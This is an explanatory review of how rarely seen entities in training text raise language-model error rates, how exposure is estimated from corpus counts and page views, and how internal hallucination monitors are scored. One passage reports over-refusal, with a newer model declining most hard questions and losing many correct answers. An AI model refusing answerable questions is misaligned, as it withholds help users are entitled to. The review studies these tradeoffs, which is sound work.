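# Rare entities, hallucination and the reliability of internal monitors in language models

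## Long-tail knowledge, hallucination and internal monitors

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a sentence from a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Most of what a model can answer without looking anything up comes from this corpus, which covers entities (the people, films, diseases, drugs or court cases that a question might be about) very unevenly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answer less accurately when the corpus holds little on the subject. Several research groups have built monitors that use signals inside a model to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on a model in a niche field needs to know whether such a monitor still works on rare entities, because the model errs most on them.

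### One question about two people

Language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of someone less famous, the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

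Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a working scientist's may appear on one page or none. During training, the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) shift slightly after each batch of text to improve the next prediction. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected shift from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A recurring fact keeps shifting the parameters in the same direction, whereas later text can easily overwrite the small shift from a fact that appears once.

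A language model splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Traces of a well-known person can appear in very early layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists single neurons tied to particular people, such as neuron 10941 in layer 2 for Barack Obama, though it marks the match as trustworthy for Obama but not for Mark Twain. *Before the Word* (2026) recounts that Meng and colleagues (2022) located the hidden states that matter for a factual association, and that Geva and colleagues (2023) worked out how a model extracts an attribute of the subject during recall.

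Language models contain a birth date for Einstein that can be extracted, but probably not one for Kalai. They do have some associations with Kalai's name, though. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three chatbots each gave a plausible but incorrect computer-science title.

From the final hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. For Einstein, nearly all of the probability should fall on one date. The question about Kalai also calls for a date, so the probability spreads thinly over many dates, and the model samples one. To the user, "03-07" looks as certain as "14-03", because any difference between the two cases is in the hidden states and probabilities, which the user never sees.

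### A few names take most of the mentions

The gap between Einstein and Kalai is typical of how names occur in text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the public training corpus of the model OLMo-2. China had 441 million mentions, about 65 times as many as Luxembourg, which is still a common name with 6.8 million.

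The drop-off is steeper among rarer entities. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the entity mentions in English Wikipedia and trained small models on the labelled text. They found about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, an average of under 60 each, but very few entities are mentioned close to that often. Here are the entities grouped by how many hyperlinks mention them. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so the number of links to an entity is close to the number of articles that mention it.

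| Hyperlinks | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2–10 | 2,200,000 | 51% |
| 11–100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101–1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| over 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

Statisticians call this shape Zipfian. In the textbook version, frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth most mentioned entity gets a tenth as many mentions as the first, and the millionth gets a millionth as many. If 7 million entities followed that rule exactly, the top thousand would account for about 46% of all mentions.

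Part of the reason is that writers need famous things to explain obscure ones, but seldom the reverse. The Wikipedia articles on the quarterback Josh Allen and his teammates mention the Buffalo Bills and the National Football League. An article on the league has no room to mention every player who has appeared in it, so mentions of the league accumulate.

The long tail is the many entities and facts that each appear only a few times in the training text. Badhe and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed definition, and their own also includes low-resource languages and poorly digitised history. Exposure is how often an entity, or a pair of entities, occurred in the pretraining corpus. The count for the pair often matters more. To judge whether a model had a fair chance to learn where Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in which Dante and Florence both appear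 (their co-occurrence). When researchers can't count occurrences in the corpus, they use popularity instead, usually measured by Wikipedia page views.

A language model stores a fact in its parameters if some prompt can bring the fact out without help from a document or search engine. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They cut a Wikipedia passage off just before the fact and had the model finish the sentence, or used the passage as the lead-in to a direct question. A fact counted as encoded if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. To count as known, it also had to come out in answer to four separate questions without the passage, two of which asked for the subject given the object.

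Recall drops much more than encoding for rare entities. Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts in the rare group and 84.6% in the popular one. So a wrong answer about a rare entity doesn't prove that the fact is missing, and a monitor may be able to find some trace of the right answer. However, encoding could be much lower for subjects with no Wikipedia article, such as a local court ruling.

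### Wrong answers, refusals and misread documents

From here on, hallucination means a wrong answer that the model states as fact. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) similarly uses the term for "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". If a model gives a wrong date but says it is guessing, the answer is an error but not a hallucination.

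A refusal is another separate outcome, and leaving refusals out of the count can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, declines 60, and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is 30% overall and 75% on the questions it attempted, and it has hallucinated at most ten times. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Yona and colleagues therefore want both accuracies reported.

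Refusal can depend on whether a name seems familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in its Claude model that is on by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal, which switches the default off, and Claude answers. A question about the unknown "Michael Batkin" leaves the default on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. Claude can also make up an answer without this intervention when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

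Other models hardly refuse at all. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, collected 2,520 answers about athletes from four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family. Two thirds of the questions concerned athletes who were obscure or invented, but only two of the answers were refusals and one was hedged.

Researchers call errors that contradict the supplied text intrinsic hallucinations, and errors about the outside world extrinsic hallucinations. Only the extrinsic kind matters for the long tail. If a user pastes in a contract and the model's summary gets the notice period wrong, the error is intrinsic and has little to do with how often the model saw the fact in training, because the contract contained the correct period. Kalai and colleagues give a small example of an intrinsic hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in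 ten separate trials.

### Scoring a monitor

Three kinds of signal can indicate that an answer may be wrong. A probe is a small classifier, trained on hidden states, that estimates whether the answer is right. Output-based methods use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or check whether several sampled answers agree, for example on a person's birthday. Stated confidence is the model's reply, in words or as a percentage, when asked how sure it is. An internal monitor is a detector that needs access to the model's workings, so probes and methods that use token probabilities qualify. Comparing samples and asking for confidence need only a chat interface.

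AUROC and calibration both measure how good such a signal is, and people often confuse them. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

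Suppose a model gives five birthdays and gets three right, and three monitors each assign a confidence score to every answer. A low score means a high risk that the answer is wrong.

| Answer | Correct? | Mixed monitor | Flat monitor | Inflated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 4 | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
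| 5 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The mixed monitor ranks the wrong answer lower in five of them, for a score of 0.83. Its only error is ranking answer 3 above answer 4. The flat monitor, an example from Yona and colleagues, gives every answer 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help find the wrong ones. The inflated monitor ranks every pair correctly, although its confidence is 97% for a batch that is 60% correct. Rescaling the numbers afterwards can fix the inflated monitor but not the flat one.

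Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that errs on 25% of questions and an operator who withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, the operator also withholds 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 this loss is about 28%, and it drops below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher.

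### Error rates and monitor quality

How often the model errs on rare entities is a separate question from whether the monitor can distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. It is easy to mistake evidence about the error rate for evidence about the monitor, and a hypothetical case shows how serious this mistake can be.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common entities and 100 about rare ones, with each set forming a frequency band (a group with similar exposure). It gets 10 wrong in the common band and 60 wrong in the rare one. A monitor that detects only rarity assigns a risk of 0.1 to every common question and 0.6 to every rare one. This monitor is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.77, well within the published range, but its AUROC within either band is 0.5. A pharmacist who asked only about rare drugs would get the same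 warning every time, so the warnings wouldn't help identify which answers to check.

Real models carry a strong familiarity signal of this sort. In the Bielik models, Brzezinka separated famous names from obscure or invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95, using hidden activity from before the first word of the answer. Even the smallest model had this signal, although under a strict grader it described none of 42 famous athletes fully correctly in all five attempts. The largest model did so for 19.

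Telling right answers from wrong ones about those famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, in the largest model, but results varied widely across models and grading thresholds. Brzezinka calls that figure suggestive rather than established, and 42 athletes, divided into right and wrong answers, are too few to support a much firmer conclusion.

The study also can't settle the question for rare names, because it graded answers for correctness only on the famous athletes. Brzezinka chose obscure athletes whom the models almost certainly could not describe, and without any right answers, there is no way to test whether a monitor ranks right answers above wrong ones. A fair test needs rare entities that the model sometimes gets right. Gemini-3-Pro recalls 63% of the rare facts it has encoded, which suggests that stronger models should provide plenty of them.

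## Estimating how often a model has seen an entity

Testing a monitor on rare entities requires knowing which entities are rare for that model. Researchers usually start by identifying the entity each question is about and collecting its aliases (other names for it). They then choose a corpus, ideally the one the model trained on, and count either the entity's mentions or its co-occurrences with the answer. Next, they group the questions by count into logarithmic bands (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on), because the difference between 5 mentions and 50 probably matters a lot to a model, while the difference between 5,005 and 5,050 hardly matters. Zero doesn't fit on a logarithmic scale, so entities with no mentions need their own band.

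Every step can go wrong, and some of the worst errors affect the rare entities.

### Counting documents about Dante and Florence

Kandpal and colleagues first ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text to record which documents mention each entity. For example, a document that begins "Dante was born in Florence in what is now Italy", which answers the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", is listed under Dante Alighieri, Florence and Italy. The linking took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

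The pipeline then runs the linker on the question together with all the accepted answers (Florence, City of Florence and Italy). It takes Florence from the answers because it is the most common entity there. It takes Dante from the question because, of the entities there, Dante shares the most documents with Florence. It estimates exposure as the number of documents listed for both entities.

The researchers drop a question if no document is on both lists, because the most likely cause is a linking error. This is reasonable for trivia, but it also removes any question whose answer was actually absent from the model's training data.

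A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, the researchers took 300 question-and-answer pairs from the trivia collection TriviaQA and read one shared document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant but not enough. The researchers count both groups in their reported precision of about 60%, but the 33% is the better guide to whether a model could have learned the fact. If that rate also held for rare pairs, there would be a 30% chance that a pair's three shared documents all lacked the answer.

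Counting the documents that mention just one of the two entities is simpler, but Kandpal and colleagues conclude that these single counts look useful overall only because common entities co-occur with more things. Over all questions, accuracy rises with the count for the question entity and with the count for the answer entity. But among pairs that share fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy, even though the single counts can still vary enormously within this group. For example, Florence appears in a huge number of documents, but that doesn't help a model answer a question about an obscure painter who was born there.

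Computing a pair count requires the right answer. The count is therefore good for sorting test questions into bands, but a user with a new question can't compute it.

### Searching for strings and labelling entities

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a much faster tool, which counts exact strings of any length. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "Dante Alighieri" begins are next to each other in this list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. Each search takes about 40 steps in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, because every step halves the part of the list left to search. The index for a corpus of that size took about two days to build and fills 10 terabytes of disk, but a count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

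Anyone can run these counts online. The documentation for infini-gram lists a 4.6-trillion-token index of the training text of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model. The tool can also count how often two names occur together. Two settings added in June 2024 limit how far apart the names may be and how many occurrences of a very common name the tool examines. A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index of the raw text to make even larger collections searchable.

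These tools count occurrences, whereas Kandpal and colleagues count documents. A biography that names Dante 60 times adds 60 to the occurrence count but only 1 to the document count, so the two kinds of count shouldn't go into the same set of bands.

The bigger problem is shared names. A string search for "Buffalo" counts the city, the animal and the football team together. In LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues avoided this by labelling each mention, before counting, with the identifier of its entry in Wikidata, a free database of entities. They matched mentions to entries using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In the article on Josh Allen, one "Buffalo" has the identifier of the Buffalo Bills and another has that of the city.

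The researchers compared LMEnt with string search on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. LMEnt found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the string search used. Its precision stayed at 97% or higher however many passages it returned. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases.

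Aliases made the search worse, even though leaving them out misses real mentions, because some aliases usually refer to something else. Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo, New York, for example, include "City of Light", which most writers use for Paris. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to keep only the aliases that refer to one entity, which removes aliases such as "us" for the United States. This undercounts anything that people mostly call by an ambiguous name.

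Labels can also be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors, including an Australian outlaw whom the linker had matched to a science-fiction story. Labelling is also slow. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 graphics processors, and at that speed the same processors would need more than 17 years to label OLMo 2's training text.

LMEnt is small, but it records when the model saw each passage. The suite includes 12 models of up to a billion parameters, with a saved copy (a checkpoint) after every 1,000 training steps. Researchers can count an entity's mentions up to a given checkpoint and then test the model saved at that point.

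A narrower search picks up fewer mentions that don't state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact only when its subject and object appear in the same sentence, allowing for aliases and differences in case. In the paper's example, a sentence describing the Boeing 747 as an airliner designed and manufactured by Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as one occurrence of the fact that Boeing makes the 747. A sentence about Boeing delaying a 747 delivery would also count, although it doesn't say who made the plane. The method also misses facts spread over two sentences, such as "Dante was a poet. He was born in Florence."

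These misses may partly explain why the models know some facts with a count of zero. The curve Christoph and colleagues fitted to their models' multiple-choice answers gives a 12% chance of a correct answer for a fact with no matches. Lucky or educated guesses could also account for this, but because of the misses, a count of zero is weak evidence that the model never saw the fact.

### Stand-ins for a secret corpus

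Most leading developers don't publish their training text, so researchers usually estimate how often a model has seen an entity from its Wikipedia page views, which are free and take seconds to look up. Mozafari and colleagues tested this estimate by counting how often entities appear in the full 7.4-trillion-token corpus of the open OLMo 3 models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest.

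They also had OLMo judge which of two entities was more popular, and turned these judgments into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from individual games. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with exposure. This correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Entities | Page views | Judgements by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
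| Highest exposure | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Lowest exposure | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The researchers describe 0.76 as a strong correlation that validates exposure as a measure of real-world popularity. It is less impressive than it looks, because the sample contains only the two extremes. A signal that separated the two groups perfectly but put each group in random order would score 0.75. Page views are good at distinguishing famous people from obscure ones, but within the low-exposure group the correlation was only 0.003. Some of that drop occurs because any correlation tends to shrink within a narrow group, but page views are still almost useless for ordering obscure people.

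The model's own judgements did better among rare entities, though 0.31 is still weak. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) instead uses the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of an entity's name. For Llama-2-7B, this had a correlation of 0.68 with page views. The method needs access to token probabilities, and it could overestimate how often the model has seen an obscure film whose title is an everyday phrase.

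Another option is to count the statements about an entity in Wikidata. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines this count with page views, links, references, article length and other statistics, weighting each by how well it predicted the scores of 34 models. It also allows for the type of entity and the difficulty of the facts in question. Even so, the correlation between estimated difficulty and the scores on held-out questions was only −0.40 (negative because harder questions get lower scores). Statement counts alone may well predict scores less accurately.

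Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata covers non-English entities and marginalised topics poorly. A village in Mali could have few statements because few volunteers have worked on it, even if the training text includes plenty of French news about it. Their benchmark also leaves out any entity that lacks one of the statistics, which probably excludes many of the rarest.

A related measure is the number of facts in a database that have the entity as their answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses this measure and acknowledges that it reflects the popularity of an entity, not the frequency of a complete fact. Page views and counts of Wikidata statements have the same limitation. All three give Dante a single score, whether the question is about his birthplace or the name of his notary.

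When a model's training data is unavailable, counts from another open corpus can serve as a substitute. For TriviaQA questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the question's entity and its answer in five corpora. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. They were 0.94 or higher among the four web-based collections, and the lowest all involved Wikipedia. Gottesman and colleagues found that counting how often two entities appear together in Wikipedia tracked accuracy better than page views did. This was also true of three models trained elsewhere on much broader text.

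These results justify using one large English web corpus to rank general-knowledge questions by exposure for a model trained on another. The count itself can't be treated as the model's exposure, because the rank correlation can be high even if one corpus has a hundred times as many mentions as the other. The results also provide little evidence about the rarest entities, since most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents and the researchers had already dropped the questions with none. A developer that licensed a medical archive could have trained its model on thousands of documents about a drug that the open web hardly mentions.

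The size of the corpus used for counting also matters. GPT-3's training text is secret, so Kandpal and colleagues scaled up the counts from a much smaller corpus, OpenWebText, and put the results in an appendix with a warning. A count of zero stays zero after scaling, so this method can miss rare entities. If an entity appears in ten training documents and the open corpus is a random tenth of the training text, there is a 35% chance that the open corpus contains none of the ten.

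For a model with a secret corpus, the most defensible choice is a pair count from a large open corpus, and preferably from two.

### Copies and dates

Duplicated text makes any of these counts harder to interpret. Suppose 300 websites copy a press release that names a small company once. If the copies stayed in the training text, the model saw the name 300 times, but always beside the same few facts. If the developer removed duplicates, the model saw it once, and a count from the raw web is 300 times too high. A count can also be too low if the model trained on the same text more than once. Some LMEnt models went through their corpus six times, so they saw every mention six times.

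Page views can also overstate exposure when an entity is newer than the corpus or became famous after the corpus ended. A drug that regulators approve after the cutoff, for example, may have many page views but no exposure. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when the OLMo corpus ends, and give Greenland as an example of a place whose popularity may have risen since. Anyone who uses page views should likewise stop counting at the model's training cutoff, but many developers give only an approximate date for it.

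### One university in two bands

The documentation for both search tools uses the example string "University of Washington". The first count below comes from infini-gram, and the other two come from infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page.

| Corpus | Matches | Logarithmic band |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM and RedPajama are open web-based training sets: RedPajama | 2,349,754 | 1 million to 10 million |
| DCLM | 3,202,538 | 1 million to 10 million |
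| Common Crawl, one snapshot from 2025 | 893,632 | 100,000 to 1 million |

The university falls one band lower in the Common Crawl snapshot than in either of the other corpora. At least part of the gap probably comes from differences in corpus size, and dividing each count by the size of its corpus helps correct for that. The RedPajama index holds about 1.39 trillion tokens, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, so the name appears about 1.7 times per million tokens. At that rate, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of similar text would have seen the name about 17 million times, which would put the university in a third band.

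None of these numbers is an exact count of mentions of the university, either, because the string also matches "University of Washington Press" and misses every "UW".

The choice of band hardly matters for such a well-known university, but for a rare entity it could change which group a test question belongs to. The DCLM count is 3.6 times the Common Crawl count, and the same ratio would turn 4 mentions of a local court case into 14. If entities were spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, a 3.6-fold difference would move about 55% of them up a band.

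A constant ratio doesn't change the order of the entities, though. When the corpus is only a stand-in, ranking the questions by count and splitting them into equal groups, such as fifths, is therefore safer than using fixed limits like 10 and 100. Ratios do vary between entities, so it is also worth sorting the questions with a second corpus and checking whether the monitor's results for the rarest group change.

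## How error rates change with entity frequency

Kandpal and colleagues sorted questions by exposure to compare models' accuracy on rare and common facts. They tested two open model families whose training text was public, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

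### Ten documents and ten thousand

On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Even on questions with more than 100,000 such documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata facts. They used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each question's subject. They also found a strong correlation between popularity and accuracy, so the pattern doesn't depend on one way of estimating exposure.

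Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder by measuring how accurately people answered Natural Questions, another standard question set. Five people had answered each question, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

The people in this comparison could see the background text, so it shows that rare questions are easy to answer by reading, perhaps because they tend to be simple and the Wikipedia articles are shorter. It doesn't show that people remember rare facts better than models do. A more useful control was to give the GPT-Neo models the paragraph that contained the answer. Their accuracy then also fell as the number of relevant documents rose, so they had trouble with the rare questions only when they had to answer from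 memory.

To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each logarithmic band, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions with few, because the first model had got most of them wrong.

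The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. That slight overall decline is unlikely to explain the large drop on common facts. The experiment is less informative about rare facts, because the first model already got few of them right. It can't show, for example, how much a model gains from a third relevant document compared with a thirtieth.

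### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, but the final scores leave out 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 3 one about the year of the Battle of Hastings, and tier 5 one about the year Eliot, Maine, was founded. A tier 7 question asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into.

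Many of the harder questions are about computer scientists. The model has to name the person's research area and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. It gets half a mark for the research area alone.

Li sorted the questions into tiers by testing them on six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six models missed. Accuracy falls from tier to tier partly because of how Li defined the tiers, so the fall alone can't show that exposure matters.

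Accuracy tended to rise with separate measures of prominence. For 78 questions with page-view data, the correlation between page views and the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77. For the computer scientists, the correlation with citation counts was about 0.58. The median researcher in tier 3 had 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in tier 7.

Some of the remaining variation probably comes from how often text states the particular fact. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. For entities with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models got 30% of names and 26% of founding years right. For those with articles in 16 or more editions, they got 73% of names right but only 47% of years.

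The type of entity matters for the same reason. Founding years of journals were about 20 percentage points easier than the number of Wikipedia editions would predict, and those of towns and other places were 31 points harder. Li suggests that citations repeatedly pair a journal's name with dates, whereas a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its article. By the same logic, a question about a famous drug can concern a rarely mentioned fact, such as its discontinued paediatric dose.

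### Larger models know more, but newer ones don't

Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy over the seven tiers rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

Newer open models show no detectable improvement in factual knowledge over older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month at a fixed size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that interval is almost 4 points a year, so the estimate doesn't rule out an improvement. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

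Li's explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving many problems, but it has to store each arbitrary fact separately. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits, and even a more capable model can't work it out from other information. Earlier estimates of language models' storage capacity range from roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

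Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed an earlier version of the study. The flat trend over time held in all their checks, including separate adjustments for each vendor and each model family. It also held when the scoring penalised wrong answers more than refusals. This check matters because Li's current scoring treats the two the same, so growing caution in newer models could hide a gain in knowledge.

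The test is much better for comparing models' knowledge than for estimating their size. Li had also used it to estimate the size of closed models, but those estimates proved unreliable. After Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed faulty questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Kandpal and colleagues had made a pessimistic forecast from a similar straight line. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, then extended the line to the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction, they give a quadrillion parameters as an example of the size a model would need, but in a later section they give more than a quintillion, a thousand times as many.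 Because the line is so shallow, a small change in slope can move the answer by orders of magnitude. The human target was also very demanding, since the people could read the source text.

Models have since learned many obscure facts at far smaller sizes. On tier 5, Llama 3.1 scores 3% with 8 billion parameters and 22% with 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3 scores 64% with 671 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 84% with 1.6 trillion and its reasoning mode on. These results suggest that a model can recall facts like the founding year of a small town in Maine with fewer than a quadrillion parameters. They don't directly test the forecast, because the questions are different and the tiers aren't based on document counts.

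Extrapolating accuracy in a straight line is especially risky for a narrow group of rare facts. Li models accuracy within a tier as an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero until models are big enough, then climbs and levels off. The sorting procedure produces some of that shape, but a fixed store of facts that fills with the most common ones first would also produce it. Tier 7 is still on the flat part of its curve, where a tenfold increase in model size adds only about 2 points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 27 more tenfold increases, but this is not a forecast, because accuracy on an S-shaped curve would rise faster after the flat part.

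### Not knowing and stating falsehoods

The prompts for BLOOM and GPT-Neo were lists in which every question had an answer, which made refusals unlikely. When the models didn't give the right answer, they usually gave a wrong one, so accuracy was enough to work out the error rate. Chat models can refuse to answer, so accuracy and the rate of false answers need to be measured separately.

The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for five of the models Li tested. Refusals make up most of the remainder, and answers that earned half marks account for some of it.

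| Model (correct / wrong, %) | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 / 1 | 96 / 4 | 95 / 4 | 67 / 31 | 20 / 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 / 1 | 94 / 5 | 91 / 5 | 60 / 15 | 20 / 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 / 1 | 65 / 5 | 25 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 4 / 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 / 36 | 36 / 64 | 15 / 85 | 6 / 93 | 8 / 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 12 | 26 / 12 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 6 |

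On tier 7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both score 20%, but GPT-5.5 gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini gives far fewer correct answers than either of them but is wrong on only 6% of the questions, so a model with low accuracy can still give few wrong answers.

A simple formula separates the two things that determine the number of falsehoods:

wrong answers = (1 − correct answers) × guessing rate

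The guessing rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. On tier 7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each fail to answer 80% of questions correctly. The guessing rate is about 90% for GPT-5.5 and 25% for Claude Fable 5, so GPT-5.5 gives wrong answers to about 72% of all tier 7 questions and Claude Fable 5 to 20%.

Exposure mostly affects the first part of the formula. The guessing rate varies widely between models, even those from the same company. Over tiers 5 to 7, Li puts it at 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and at 3% to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Differences in training are a much more plausible cause than differences in how often the models had seen the facts.

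The guessing rate can also fall as entities get rarer. Llama 3.1 8B answers 12% of tier 4 questions wrongly but 3% of tier 5 questions, even though it has learned much less about tier 5 entities. Its guessing rate drops from about 16% to 3%, possibly because it half-recognises the names in tier 4 but treats those in tier 5 as unfamiliar. The "known entity" circuit that Anthropic described in Claude would produce this pattern.

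The wording of the questions may also contribute. Every question about a computer scientist ends with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. These questions make up about a quarter of tier 4 and half of tier 5, but only about 30% of tier 6, where Llama's wrong answers stay at 2%. The wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Models also guess more on some kinds of question than on others. Li found wrong-answer rates of 37% to 47% on questions about founding years and under 1% on questions about capitals. Capitals are better known, but years are also easy to invent, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible. The same risk probably applies to court docket numbers and drug approval dates.

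A model that refuses more questions can make fewer errors but also give far fewer correct answers. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of questions correctly and 8% wrongly. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and answered 15% correctly and 1% wrongly. Li attributes most of the gap in the two models' overall scores to refusal policy. If that is right, the newer model gave up about 62 correct answers for every 7 wrong ones it avoided. But it may not have known some of those answers, and a refusal doesn't show whether it did.

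### Asking for everything a model knows

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, or to return an empty list if they didn't know the entity. A language model then compared each list with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages. This method can measure what a model leaves out, which a question with one answer can't.

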